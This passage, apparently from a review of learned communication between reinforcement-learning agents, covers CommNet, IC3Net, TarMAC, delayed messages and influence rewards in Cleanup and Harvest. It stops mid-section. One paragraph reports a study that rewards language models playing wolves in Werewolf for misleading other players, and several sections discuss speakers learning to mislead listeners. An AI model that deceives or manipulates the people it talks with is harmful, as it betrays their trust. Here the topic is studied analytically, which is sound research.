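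Kapoor and colleagues add a penalty on message length and show that agents can learn when a more precise message justifies the penalty. In an 8-by-8 gridworld, a speaker directed a listener to one of six goals, and the pair always succeeded. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for a goal that came up in about half of episodes and 16 bits for one that came up in 0.3%. The method also reduced traffic more than tenfold without lowering performance when added to four existing systems, some of which use attention or gates to control who hears a message.

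Some researchers still avoid passing gradients. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) keeps messages discrete throughout training to stay closer to human language. Others doubt that agents should have to invent their whole communication protocol. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* criticises learned protocols as brittle and hard to debug, and *When to Communicate* (2026) cites evidence that communication with a designed structure outperforms the purely learned kind as environments grow more complex.

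Researchers have also applied the idea to language models, which can pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews eighteen such methods. Most need no training, so they pass internal states forward but no gradients back. They also require access to the models' internals, and people cannot read the messages. Training the whole system jointly can shape both the messages and how the models interpret them, but Liu notes that it requires the most data and computing power.

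In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a chain of language-model agents on correct answers, with each agent adding internal states for the next to read. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the trained chain solved 76.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 50.0% for agents that exchanged text and 56.7% for agents that exchanged internal states without training. On the 2025 competition its lead was much smaller, 56.7% against 53.3% for both alternatives. Some of the gain may come from training on 210 mathematics problems, which the comparison systems did not receive.

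It is also unclear whether the speakers learned anything. The paper's text describes gradients that pass through every agent, but the caption of its overview diagram describes training only the last agent in the chain. If the caption is right, training taught that agent to read messages better but did not change the speakers.

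## Choosing when and to whom to speak in traffic and pursuit tasks

The switch riddle had at most four prisoners and ten days. When ten or twenty agents act together for longer, each can receive a message from every other agent on every step, and most of those messages are irrelevant to its next action. If the whole team shares one reward, an agent also learns little about its own contribution. Three systems from 2016 to 2018, CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC, address these problems, and all three use differentiable communication. Most of the evidence about them comes from two tasks, a traffic junction and a pursuit game called predator-prey.

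### The two tasks

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced both CommNet and the traffic junction task. Cars enter a grid at random times, each with a fixed route. On every step, a car either moves one square along its route or brakes. Two cars collide if they occupy the same square, which carries a 10-point penalty. Each car also loses 0.01 points times the number of steps since it arrived, on every step, so the penalty for waiting grows over time. An episode is a success if no cars collide.

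The predator-prey task comes from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), which introduced IC3Net. Several predators search a grid for one stationary prey. Each predator loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, where it stays and earns points. In the mixed version, it earns 0.05 points per step there regardless of what the others do. The cooperative version multiplies this reward by the number of predators on the prey, and the competitive version divides it by that number.

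| Task | Grid | Agents | Field of view | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, easy | 7×7, two one-way roads | 5 | 3×3 or own square only | 20 |
| Traffic, medium | 14×14, one two-way junction | 10 | 3×3 or own square only | 40 |
| Traffic, hard | 18×18, four two-way junctions | 20 | 3×3 or own square only | 60 |
| Predator-prey, small | 5×5 | 3 | Own square only | 20 |
| Predator-prey, medium | 10×10 | 5 | 3×3 | 40 |
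| Predator-prey, large | 20×20 | 10 | 3×3 | 80 |

In both tasks a message can be useful almost immediately. A car can brake as soon as it learns that another is approaching, and a predator can turn towards the prey. A message giving the prey's position also stays accurate for the rest of the episode. These tasks therefore test communication among many agents more than learning across long gaps between a message and its reward.

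### Averaging everyone's messages

In CommNet, every agent runs a copy of the same network. Agent $j$ turns its observation into a hidden vector $h_j$, and that vector is also its message. Each agent receives the average of the others' vectors and uses it to update its own:

$$c_j=\frac{h_1+\dots+h_J-h_j}{J-1},\qquad h_j\leftarrow f^i(h_j,c_j).$$

Here $J$ is the number of agents and $i$ counts rounds of communication. After the last round, the network turns each hidden vector into probabilities over moves. The average has the same length for any number of agents, so cars can enter and leave.

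This design also removes part of the joint exploration problem. A hidden vector depends on what its agent sees even when the network's weights are random, so the messages carry information from the start of training. In the one-bit game, this corresponds to a speaker that starts away from $x=0$. The listeners still have to learn how to use the vectors.

On the medium junction, where cars saw a 3-by-3 block, agents using the simplest network failed 20.6% of the time without communication and 2.2% with CommNet. Agents that learned to send discrete symbols from reward alone failed 15.8% of the time. With a longer-memory recurrent network, the failure rates were 9.4% without communication, 8.4% with symbols and 1.6% with CommNet. Each model trained on about 8.6 million episodes. On the easy junction, symbols learned from reward worked nearly as well as CommNet, with a failure rate of 1.1% compared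 with 0.3%.

CommNet helped much less on the hard junction, where it failed 22.5% of the time against 26.9% for silent agents. Individual runs varied by about six points, which is more than this gap. Averaging the messages probably explains part of the shortfall, because with 20 cars the one message that matters makes up only a nineteenth of what the listener receives. Listening only to nearby cars lowered the failure rate slightly, to 21.1%.

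Sukhbaatar and colleagues also looked at what the messages meant. Most were close to zero, so agents usually contributed little to the average. In tests with two cars, a few distinct kinds of message appeared when one car was at a particular place, and they coincided with the other car braking where the two might collide.

### Individual rewards and a gate

CommNet trains every agent on the team's average reward. With ten agents, one agent's action changes that average by only a tenth of its effect on the agent's own reward, while the other nine agents add noise. If the agents' rewards vary independently, an agent needs ten times as many episodes to detect the effect, by the rule of thumb used for the one-bit game. IC3Net gives each agent its own reward instead. It also adds a gate $g_j$, which is 1 if agent $j$ speaks and 0 if it stays silent:

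$$g_j^{t+1}=f^g(h_j^t),\qquad c_j^{t+1}=C\,\frac{\sum_{l\neq j}g_l^{t+1}h_l^{t+1}}{J-1},$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix.

The listener's reward trains the content of a message, because gradients pass through the message into the sender's network. A gate decides whether to send the message. Because this is a yes-or-no choice, the gate is trained with REINFORCE on the sender's own reward, and it learns to close when sending lowers that reward.

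Singh and colleagues tested the gate on a 5-by-5 grid by making the prey an agent that could send messages. The prey earned 0.05 per step until a predator caught it, and it learned to stay silent in every version of the game. Cooperative predators spoke almost all the time, while competitive predators rarely spoke and stopped once they reached the prey. A competitive predator alone on the prey earns 0.05 per step but only 0.025 after a second arrives, so it has good reason not to call the others.

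The gate therefore works as intended when speaking can hurt the speaker. It does little to limit constant talk in a cooperative team, because the reward includes no penalty for sending messages. Singh and colleagues found that fixing the gate open speeds up training in cooperative tasks, and they kept it open throughout the traffic experiments. Their traffic results are therefore evidence for individual rewards but do not test the gate.

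The two hardest tasks make it possible to separate the effects of messages and individual rewards. The cars here saw only their own square.

| Training | Large predator-prey: average steps (fewer is better) | Hard junction: success |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, shared reward | 77.4 | 47.0% |
| No messages, individual rewards | 75.0 | 35.0% |
| Messages, shared reward (CommNet) | 76.5 | 50.2% |
| Messages, individual rewards | 50.2 | 72.4% |
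| Messages, individual rewards, learned gate | 52.4 | Not tested |

Neither communication nor individual rewards help much alone. Predators that don't communicate nearly run out of time under either reward, and so do predators that communicate but share a reward. Combining communication with individual rewards saves about 25 steps. On the hard junction, cars that don't communicate do worse with individual rewards than with a shared one, perhaps because the shared reward carries more information about the traffic as a whole. CommNet already let agents communicate, but they learned to do it well only when each was rewarded for its own performance.

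The learned gate made predators about two steps slower, which is within the variation between runs. *When to Communicate* also objects that the gate is a black box, because it learns only from reward and has no explicit measure of how uncertain the agents are or how far their beliefs differ.

### Attention between sender and receiver

A gate decides whether an agent speaks to everyone or to no one. TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, lets each listener give more weight to some messages than to others. Agent $i$ sends a value $v_i$, which is the content, and a signature $k_i$, which describes the kind of agent the content is for. Agent $j$ produces a query $q_j$ describing what it needs. The match between query and signature sets the weight:

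$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp\left(q_j^{\top}k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_j^{\top}k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of a signature, normally 16 numbers. Suppose that among 20 messages, including the agent's own, one has a match score of 4 after scaling and the rest score 0. The matching message gets 74% of the weight, compared with about 5% in CommNet.

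TarMAC can have agents exchange messages more than once before they act. After the first round, each agent combines what it heard with its hidden vector and produces a new signature, value and query. All agents share the same policy weights. Training updates these weights using a central value estimate computed from every agent's hidden vector and action.

Das and colleagues used the traffic junction with a 3-by-3 view and averaged five runs:

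| Method | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% | 97.1% |

Reducing the content of each message to a single number hardly lowered success, so bandwidth was not limiting performance. The second round of communication mattered more, but some of its 12.5-point gain may come from the extra layer of computation it gives each agent. Cars received the most attention between two junctions, where they were about to cross other traffic again.

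A separate experiment tested targeting more directly. Four agents searched an image of coloured shapes, each seeing only the 5-by-5 patch around it, and the researchers compared attention with a plain average of the messages. When all four agents had to find red, they succeeded 89.5% of the time with either method. When they had different goals, they succeeded 85.8% of the time with attention and 82.4% with averaging. This would be expected if attention helps agents skip irrelevant messages, but the 3.4-point difference is only about one standard error.

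Attention weights never reach zero, so an agent using attention alone always reveals some information to its rivals. Das and colleagues therefore combined TarMAC's attention with IC3Net's gate, which lets an agent send nothing. In the large predator-prey game, adding attention to the gate lowered the average number of steps from 52.4 to 41.7, and a second round of communication lowered it to 35.6, over three runs.

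Attention has its own training problems. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. TarMAC's weights must add up to 1, so a listener has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. As a remedy, the paper proposes scoring each message separately with a logistic function, which allows all the scores to be low.

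### One code for several tasks

Each of these systems learned a new code for every task. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained one set of networks on several tasks at once. Their method, Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), describes every task as a list of objects with the same features, such as position and type. A shared transformer, a network built on attention, turns each agent's list into a message of ten numbers. A second attention mechanism scores each pair of sender and receiver and blocks messages between pairs that score below a threshold. The receiver combines the remaining messages and uses the result to decide which objects in its own view to focus on.

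Training also favours messages that let a separate network predict the senders' actions. This encourages positive signalling, which does not guarantee positive listening, as the matrix games showed.

The tests covered battles in the video game StarCraft, short football attacks, and AliceBob, a gridworld in which one agent can collect a diamond only while another stands on the matching button. DT2GS and RIT are multi-task methods that don't use messages. The table gives average win rates for each group of tasks.

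| Tasks | MCS | DT2GS | RIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 98% | 4% | 100% |
| AliceBob, three agents | 99% | 52% | 83% |
| StarCraft, marines | 69% | 69% | 22% |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 92% | 55% | 43% |
| Football | 79% | 66% | 5% |

A method without communication matches or beats MCS in two of the five groups. This is unsurprising in AliceBob, where each agent observes its distance to every other agent and object, so agents have little to tell each other except their intentions. RIT's 83% with three agents also looks like the result of five perfect runs and one complete failure, which would fit both the average and the spread. In the marine battles, the best threshold was 0.9, which lets few messages through.

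MCS has its clearest advantages in football and in the battles between stalkers and zealots, but even there it differs from its rivals in more than its messages. Zhu and colleagues removed the threshold and the prediction network one at a time. Each removal slowed learning or lowered the win rate, but neither shows how the same networks would perform without any messages.

### Messages that arrive late

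In the work described so far, messages arrive immediately or on the next step. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied messages that take one to five steps to arrive, with delays that the agents cannot observe. These messages may be out of date when they arrive. This delay is separate from the delay between a message and its reward.

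Their method compares each late message with two alternatives. The gain is the improvement over having no message at all, and the delay cost reflects how differently the listener would act on up-to-date information:

$$\text{gain}=Q(m_{\text{late}})-Q(\varnothing),\qquad \text{cost}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m_{\text{now}})\,\|\,\pi(m_{\text{late}})\big),$$

$$\text{score}=\text{gain}-\lambda\cdot\text{cost}.$$

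$Q$ is a learned estimate of the listener's return, and $\pi$ is a set of action probabilities derived from that estimate. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Suppose a late message raises the estimated return from 4.2 to 5.0, for a gain of 0.8. With current information the listener would go left 90% of the time, but with the late message it goes left 60% of the time. The cost is then

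$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx0.23.$$

With $\lambda=2$ the score is about 0.35, so the message is worth requesting. If the gain were only 0.3, the score would be negative.

The up-to-date message $m_{\text{now}}$ is available only during training, so afterwards each listener predicts the score from what it can observe and requests a message only if the prediction is positive. The sender predicts its own observations for the next five steps and includes these predictions in the message, so that the message is still relevant when it arrives. The listener then weights each message by its content and by the score it predicted when requesting it.

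The cost term measures a change in behaviour, and a different action is not always a worse one. Gao and colleagues link the two with a theorem. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the divergence between the listener's actual action probabilities with timely and with late messages is $\Delta_t$ at step $t$, then

$$\text{loss from delay}\le\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\sqrt{\Delta_t/2}\right].$$

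This limit is very loose. The returns of any two policies differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$, so with a constant divergence the theorem improves on this bound only if $\Delta<2(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.96$, the value used for the pursuit task, the threshold is 0.0032, about a seventieth of the divergence in the example. The theorem gives a reason to reduce the divergence, but it can't be used to predict how much a delay will reduce the reward.

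This pursuit task is harder than the earlier one. Eight predators chase four faster prey for 60 steps, and each predator sees the three nearest prey but none of its teammates. On the StarCraft map, a scout and ten attackers fight a single enemy. The table compares the method with the best of seven other communication methods in each condition, over four runs.

| Task | Delays mostly 1–2 steps | Best rival | Delays mostly 3–5 steps | Best rival |
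|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, reward | −0.93 | −1.10 | −0.97 | −1.66 |
| Eight agents covering eight landmarks, reward | −1.70 | −2.08 | −1.89 | −2.53 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten attackers, wins | 92% | 66% | 73% | 45% |

In tests on the landmark task, removing the sender's predictions hurt performance most. In the pursuit task, predicting ten steps ahead worked worse than predicting five, presumably because errors build up. On another StarCraft map, setting $\lambda$ to zero, which ignores the delay cost, or very high also lowered performance.

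The method assumes that requests travel instantly and that every message eventually arrives. Results on another map, MMM2, suggest that it helps with delay. Without delays, it won 89% of battles and the next-best method, TGCNet, won 84%. With the longest delays, it won 82% and TGCNet won 59%.

### Better messages or better policies?

When cars on the easy junction see only their own square, a higher reward is good evidence that they are communicating, because a silent car cannot know where the others are. Silent cars succeeded 30% of the time in this setting, and CommNet cars 93%. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reproduced the silent result at 30.3% and found that even fairly small discrete messages greatly improved the success rate.

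Comparisons between papers are much less informative. On the hard junction, Das and colleagues' cars succeeded 74.1% of the time without communicating, slightly more often than Singh and colleagues' communicating cars (72.4%), because Das and colleagues' cars could see the squares around them. The success rate also does not account for waiting. A car that waits for 40 steps loses 8.2 points in total, less than the penalty for one collision, so a team could raise its success rate just by braking more.

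Results depend on training as much as on the task. TGCNet, the strong rival on MMM2, won only 13% of battles in Zhu and colleagues' tests on a much simpler map with three marines on each side. A communication method can therefore look weak because its agents never learned to fight. Gao and colleagues' main comparisons include no team trained without messages, so they show which method performs best under delay but not how much the messages help.

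An open channel can also lower the reward. Singh and colleagues had ten StarCraft units search a map for one enemy. CommNet teams found it 9% of the time, while silent teams with the same shared reward found it 18% of the time. The communicating units tended to search in a group, which covers less ground. In a combat task where staying together is an advantage, CommNet teams won 88% of battles and silent teams won 52%. A hand-written rule to attack the nearest enemy, given a full view of the map, won 77%. CommNet's messages may have done little more than bring the units together, which helped in combat but hurt the search.

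Li and colleagues made reward easier to interpret by training two comparison teams in their own predator-prey game. The game was played on a 7-by-7 grid, the predators could not see each other, and at least two had to take part in a catch. One silent team trained under the same restriction, and another could see nearby teammates. Every communicating team scored between these two. The closer a team scored to the one that could see teammates, the more of the missing information its messages appear to have replaced, but only swapping the messages would show whether their content was responsible.

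## Rewarding influential messages in Cleanup and Harvest

CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC train a speaker by passing gradients back from its listeners. Jaques and colleagues instead gave the speaker an extra reward whenever its message changed what another agent was likely to do. They tested this in Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which each agent earns its own reward and can gain by exploiting the others.

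### Apples, waste and free riders

Both games come from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window. An apple is worth 1 point. An agent can also fire a beam. It loses 1 point for firing, and any agent the beam hits loses 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, and above a certain level no apples grow at all. Each episode starts just above that level, so an agent has to clean the river before any apples can grow. An agent can't pick apples while cleaning, and the others can eat whatever grows in the meantime. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by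 picking quickly, but over 1,000 steps the group does better if everyone holds back.

Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are dilemmas by changing the rules for some agents. In Cleanup, they removed those agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas, which forced restraint. The payoffs showed that an agent can gain by exploiting cooperative partners, but all agents earn more if everyone cooperates than if nobody does.

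Agents struggle to learn to communicate here for two reasons. A speaker that persuades another agent to clean benefits only after the waste has cleared, the apples have grown and the speaker has reached them. The speaker may also do better by misleading the others. Jaques and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's result from economics that cheap talk carries less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. The agents still have useful information to share, since an agent cleaning the river may not see whether apples have appeared in the field.

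### How the influence reward works

The reward uses the same calculation as the causal influence score from the matrix games, but as a training signal. Suppose agent $k$ sends message $m$ to agent $j$, whose view is $s_j$, and $j$ then takes action $a$ with probability $p(a\mid m,s_j)$. The algorithm compares this with $\bar p(a\mid s_j)$, the average over every message $m'$ that $k$ might have sent, weighted by $p(m'\mid s_j)$, with everything else unchanged (including $j$'s memory). The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, added up over all listeners:

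$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k}\sum_a p(a\mid m,s_j)\ln\frac{p(a\mid m,s_j)}{\bar p(a\mid s_j)}.$$

The message policy learns from $\alpha e_k+\beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is the speaker's own task reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The policy that chooses moves learns from $e_k$ alone.

Suppose a listener in Cleanup can either walk to the field or keep cleaning. The speaker sends A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The listener walks to the field with probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B, so the average is $0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9=0.42$. The speaker's rewards are

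$$\text{A: }\;0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.42}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.58}\approx0.03,\qquad \text{B: }\;0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.42}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.58}\approx0.51.$$

The speaker's reward for B is about 17 times as large because B moves the listener much further from its usual behaviour. With the weight that worked best in Harvest, $\beta=4.8$, sending B to a single listener would give the speaker about as much reward as collecting two and a half apples. Before weighting, the reward averages 0.13 over all the speaker's messages, which is the mutual information between message and action in this situation.

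The weights $p(m'\mid s_j)$ depend on what the listener sees. If they depended on what the speaker sees, a speaker with a perfect code would get no reward for influence, because it would always send the same message in a given situation, and the weighted average of the listener's responses would equal its actual response.

The influence reward gives the speaker feedback one step after its message, when the listener chooses its next action. This avoids the delay and the unrelated rewards that made it hard to learn a symbol's value in the long one-bit task. The influence reward also uses the listener's probabilities for all actions, so it doesn't depend on which action the listener happens to sample.

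### A listener that has not learned to respond

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might use its moves to influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages are different because nothing forces the listener to act on them. The listener's moves are trained only on its own task reward, so messages should influence it only when they help it earn more reward.

That describes a trained listener reasonably well, but it doesn't explain how learning starts. In the one-bit guessing game, where the listener copies the symbol with probability $\tfrac12+y$, a speaker that uses both symbols equally often earns an influence reward of about $2y^2$ for either one. This is 0.005 at $y=0.05$ and zero at $y=0$, where the listener ignores the symbol. The speaker then has nothing to learn from, however quickly the feedback arrives. The problem is worse with the biased bit, because the listener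 does best to ignore the symbols until they are right 70% of the time, and the influence reward can be zero until then. Eccles and colleagues note that this reward acts only on the speaker, and they added one for the listener.

The argument has a second gap. Even when $y$ is above zero, both symbols earn the same influence reward whatever the bit is, so the speaker has no reason to match its symbol to the bit. If it uses one symbol less often, that symbol earns more, which only pushes the speaker to use both equally. The link between symbols and facts must therefore come from something else, which in Cleanup and Harvest may be the layers that moves and messages share. In the matrix games, these shared layers produced signals even when nobody was listening. A listener could then discover that some of these accidental signals are useful.

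A trained listener can also be misled, because following messages may increase its reward even if they are right only on average. In the example above, B earns the speaker 0.51 whether or not there are any apples in the field. Jaques and colleagues reply that their agents meet repeatedly, so an unreliable speaker would lose influence over time. But if the listener learns to distrust the speaker only over many episodes, the speaker's training won't connect the lost influence to its false messages, since a policy gradient credits a message only with rewards later in the same episode. A listener that remembers false messages and reacts to them within the episode would be a better deterrent.

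*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards influence that clearly harms the listener. Its language models play Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the rest try to vote them out. A model playing a wolf earns influence reward when non-wolves suspect one another or avoid voting for wolves. The non-wolves already understand the language, so a wolf can exploit them from the start.

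### Results with a message channel

In the communication experiment, each agent sent all the others one symbol per step, chosen from nine in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The agents shared no network weights. Jaques and colleagues compared agents that received the influence reward with agents that had the same network architecture but learned their messages from task reward alone. In both games, the agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned significantly more as a group for most of training.

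That comparison appears as learning curves. The table below compares the method's final collective rewards with those of other methods, but the plain learner in the first row had no message channel.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
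| Influence through moves, with a learned model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Rewarding agents for influencing others through messages nearly doubled the plain learner's score in both games. Rewarding influence through moves did slightly better, so a dedicated message channel brought no obvious advantage. The version using moves had some extra help, though, because the influencing agents always acted first and the others received their moves even when the influencers were out of sight. In one Cleanup run, an agent trained with this version moved only when going for an apple, so agents that couldn't see the field could tell from its movements whether apples had grown.

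No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity-averse agents lose reward when they earn more or less than the others, so they have to see everyone's rewards. The influence reward does not require this.

The scores come from five random seeds with the best settings from a random search. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the other four can then harvest sustainably more easily, which raises their score. The influence agents still did better when the researchers weighted the collective reward by how equally the agents shared it.

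In Cleanup, the best setting had $\alpha=0$, so the message policy received no task reward and learned what to send only from its influence. In Harvest, the best setting kept the task reward, with $\alpha=1$. The search varied many settings at once, so this isn't a controlled test of $\alpha$, but the Cleanup result fits the arithmetic of the one-bit task, in which task reward is a late and noisy guide to messages. Setting $\alpha$ to zero also removes the conflict of interest, because a message policy that gets no reward from apples isn't rewarded for misleading others about them. The result therefore doesn't show that self-interested speakers learn to be honest.

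### Influence in rare moments

An agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners respond only when a message is useful to them. But a rarely used symbol would produce a similar pattern. In the worked example, the speaker sends B on one step in five, and influence is above average only on those steps.

The researchers also found a strong relation between a speaker's symbol and a listener's next action, but only on steps with above-average influence. Influence measures how much a message changes that action, so selecting those steps makes such a relation likely. Agents trained without the influence reward showed almost no relation.

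The listeners' task rewards are better evidence that the messages were useful. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also got more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest. We would expect this pattern if listeners followed only helpful messages. However, an agent that has learned well may both respond more strongly to any message and pick more apples, so the correlation doesn't establish that the messages raised its reward. Replacing the messages with ones from other episodes would test this more directly.

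### Predicting what other agents will do

Computing the influence reward requires the listener's action probabilities for messages that the speaker never sent. In the experiments above, the algorithm read these probabilities from the listener's own policy, so training was centralised even though no gradients passed between agents.

Jaques and colleagues removed this requirement by giving each agent a model of the others. The model is an extra part of the agent's network that predicts every other agent's next action from all the agents' latest actions and the agent's own view. The model learns by comparing its predictions with what the others do. To compute its influence, the agent uses the model to predict how another agent would respond to the move it made and to the moves it could have made, then calculates the same divergence as before. It counts only its influence on agents it can see,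 because its predictions for them are more accurate.

These agents had the highest score in Cleanup, 392. In both games they outperformed agents that trained the same model but received no influence reward, though training the model alone also helped. The experiment is good evidence that agents can compute a useful influence reward without access to each other's policies. But it tested only influence through moves, so it leaves open whether independent agents could learn to use a message channel this way. The model may also be least accurate about moves the agent rarely makes, since it has few examples of how others respond to them.

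### Replications and successors

There is little independent evidence for the original results. For a master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), Heemskerk trained several kinds of agents in both games with and without intrinsic rewards (rewards that do not come from the task) and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards made a difference. This is a weak test because Heemskerk used PPO instead of the original actor-critic algorithm, A3C, and did not tune PPO's settings. The documentation for an open-source version of the games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), also reports only untuned PPO results and lists A3C as untested.

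Several later methods try to distinguish helpful influence from influence in general. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the original reward ignores whether anyone benefits, and instead rewards agents for control over their own future. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) keeps a similar influence term for messages but combines it with training on how valuable the messages are. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses both influence and curiosity to encourage exploration. The influence reward also assumes that agents already know where the communication channel is. It was not enough in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where agents must find the channel first.

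In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) rewarded agents both for influencing each other and for being influenced. Two agents moved around a circle and could sense each other only when their paths crossed. Each agent's extra rewards were calculated from its own actions and observations. In one test, only the first agent knew which half of the circle was the right one, and only the first agent earned points when the second was in that half. Without the extra rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. With both, the first learned to guide it. When the researchers removed the reward for being influenced, guidance became less effective. Because the second agent had no task reward, this test goes beyond the case that Jaques and colleagues had in mind, but it shows that a reward for influence may not be enough when the listener has no reason to respond.

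Researchers still use Cleanup and Harvest, and independent learners still fail to cooperate in them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned a model of its own rewards and used it to estimate the other agents' rewards from their behavior. This resembles the earlier model of other agents, but it estimates rewards instead of actions. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with these estimates produced more than agents that saw everyone's true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. The agents exchanged no messages, so agents can learn to cooperate in these games without a communication channel.

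## Rewarding both speaking and listening in Treasure Hunt

In Cleanup and Harvest, the influence reward goes only to the speaker, which earns nothing from a listener that ignores it. Eccles and colleagues gave both the speaker and the listener an extra loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce while optimising the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The speaker's loss favours messages that depend on what it has seen, and the listener's loss favours actions that depend on the messages it receives.

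Neither loss measures whether communication is useful. A finder in Treasure Hunt could satisfy the speaker's loss by reporting its own position, and a collector could satisfy the listener's loss by walking left whenever it receives symbol 2. Eccles and colleagues accept that most policies that do well on these losses earn little task reward. They only aim to get the agents to start using the channel. Once one agent attaches some meaning to the symbols, the other can learn from it, and the task reward can improve the code.

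### The speaker's loss

Mutual information is the natural measure of how much a message depends on the speaker's situation. Write $\tau$ for the speaker's history, which is everything it has observed, done and received so far in the episode. Then

$$I(m;\tau)=H(m)-\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[H(m\mid\tau)\right].$$

Eccles and colleagues estimate $H(m)$ by averaging the speaker's message probabilities over a batch of episodes. The score is highest when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often overall but always sends the same symbol in a given situation.

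In the one-bit game, this score is about $2x^2$ near the random point, so its gradient is $4x$, which doesn't depend on the listener's $y$. A speaker that slightly favours one code will therefore come to favour it more, even if the listener ignores every symbol.

However, training directly on mutual information led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the slope of the entropy is infinite at the best policies, which leave no uncertainty about the next symbol. With two symbols and a probability $p$ of sending A, the slope is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is −2.2 at $p=0.9$ and −6.9 at $p=0.999$. If a softmax produces the probabilities, it damps this slope, so the other reason may matter more.

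That reason has to do with how the finder changes its code. Suppose it sends A for both the third and the fourth shaft, but would do better to send B for the fourth. To switch gradually, it has to pass through a point where A and B are equally likely and its entropy is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A loss that penalises all entropy makes this switch harder, so the finder can get stuck with its first code.

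Eccles and colleagues therefore keep the overall entropy high but give the entropy in each situation a target above zero. Their equation and pseudocode differ in signs and in which term the weight $\lambda$ multiplies, but the stated aim implies

$$L_{\text{signal}}=-\lambda H(m)+\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\left(H(m\mid\tau)-H_{\text{target}}\right)^2\right].$$

The target is typically about half the maximum entropy. With the five symbols of Treasure Hunt, the maximum is $\ln 5=1.61$ and the target was 0.8. With $\lambda=1$, four kinds of finder would have these losses, where lower is better:

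| What the finder does | $H(m)$ | $H(m\mid\tau)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends the same symbol | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Picks symbols at random | 1.61 | 1.61 | −0.95 |
| Follows a perfectly reliable code | 1.61 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Follows a code with some randomness | 1.61 | 0.80 | −1.61 |

A finder could hit the target by sending the main symbol for each situation about 79% of the time and splitting the rest evenly among the other symbols. On this loss, a perfectly reliable code scores hardly better than noise, because both are about equally far from the target. Task reward therefore has to push reliability above 79%, and it can outweigh the loss, which had a weight of only 0.001 in Treasure Hunt.

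A target of 0.8 is also above the 0.69 needed to switch symbols, so the finder can change its code without moving away from the target. A target of half the maximum entropy exceeds 0.69 only when there are more than four symbols. In practice, Eccles and colleagues found that the exact target made little difference.

### The listener's loss

For the listener, Eccles and colleagues compare two sets of action probabilities. One, $\pi(a\mid\tau)$, depends on the listener's full history. The other, $\bar\pi(a\mid\tau')$, depends on the same history with every message removed. To estimate the second, they run the listener's own network through the same episode with zeros in place of the messages, and train the output to match the listener's average behaviour:

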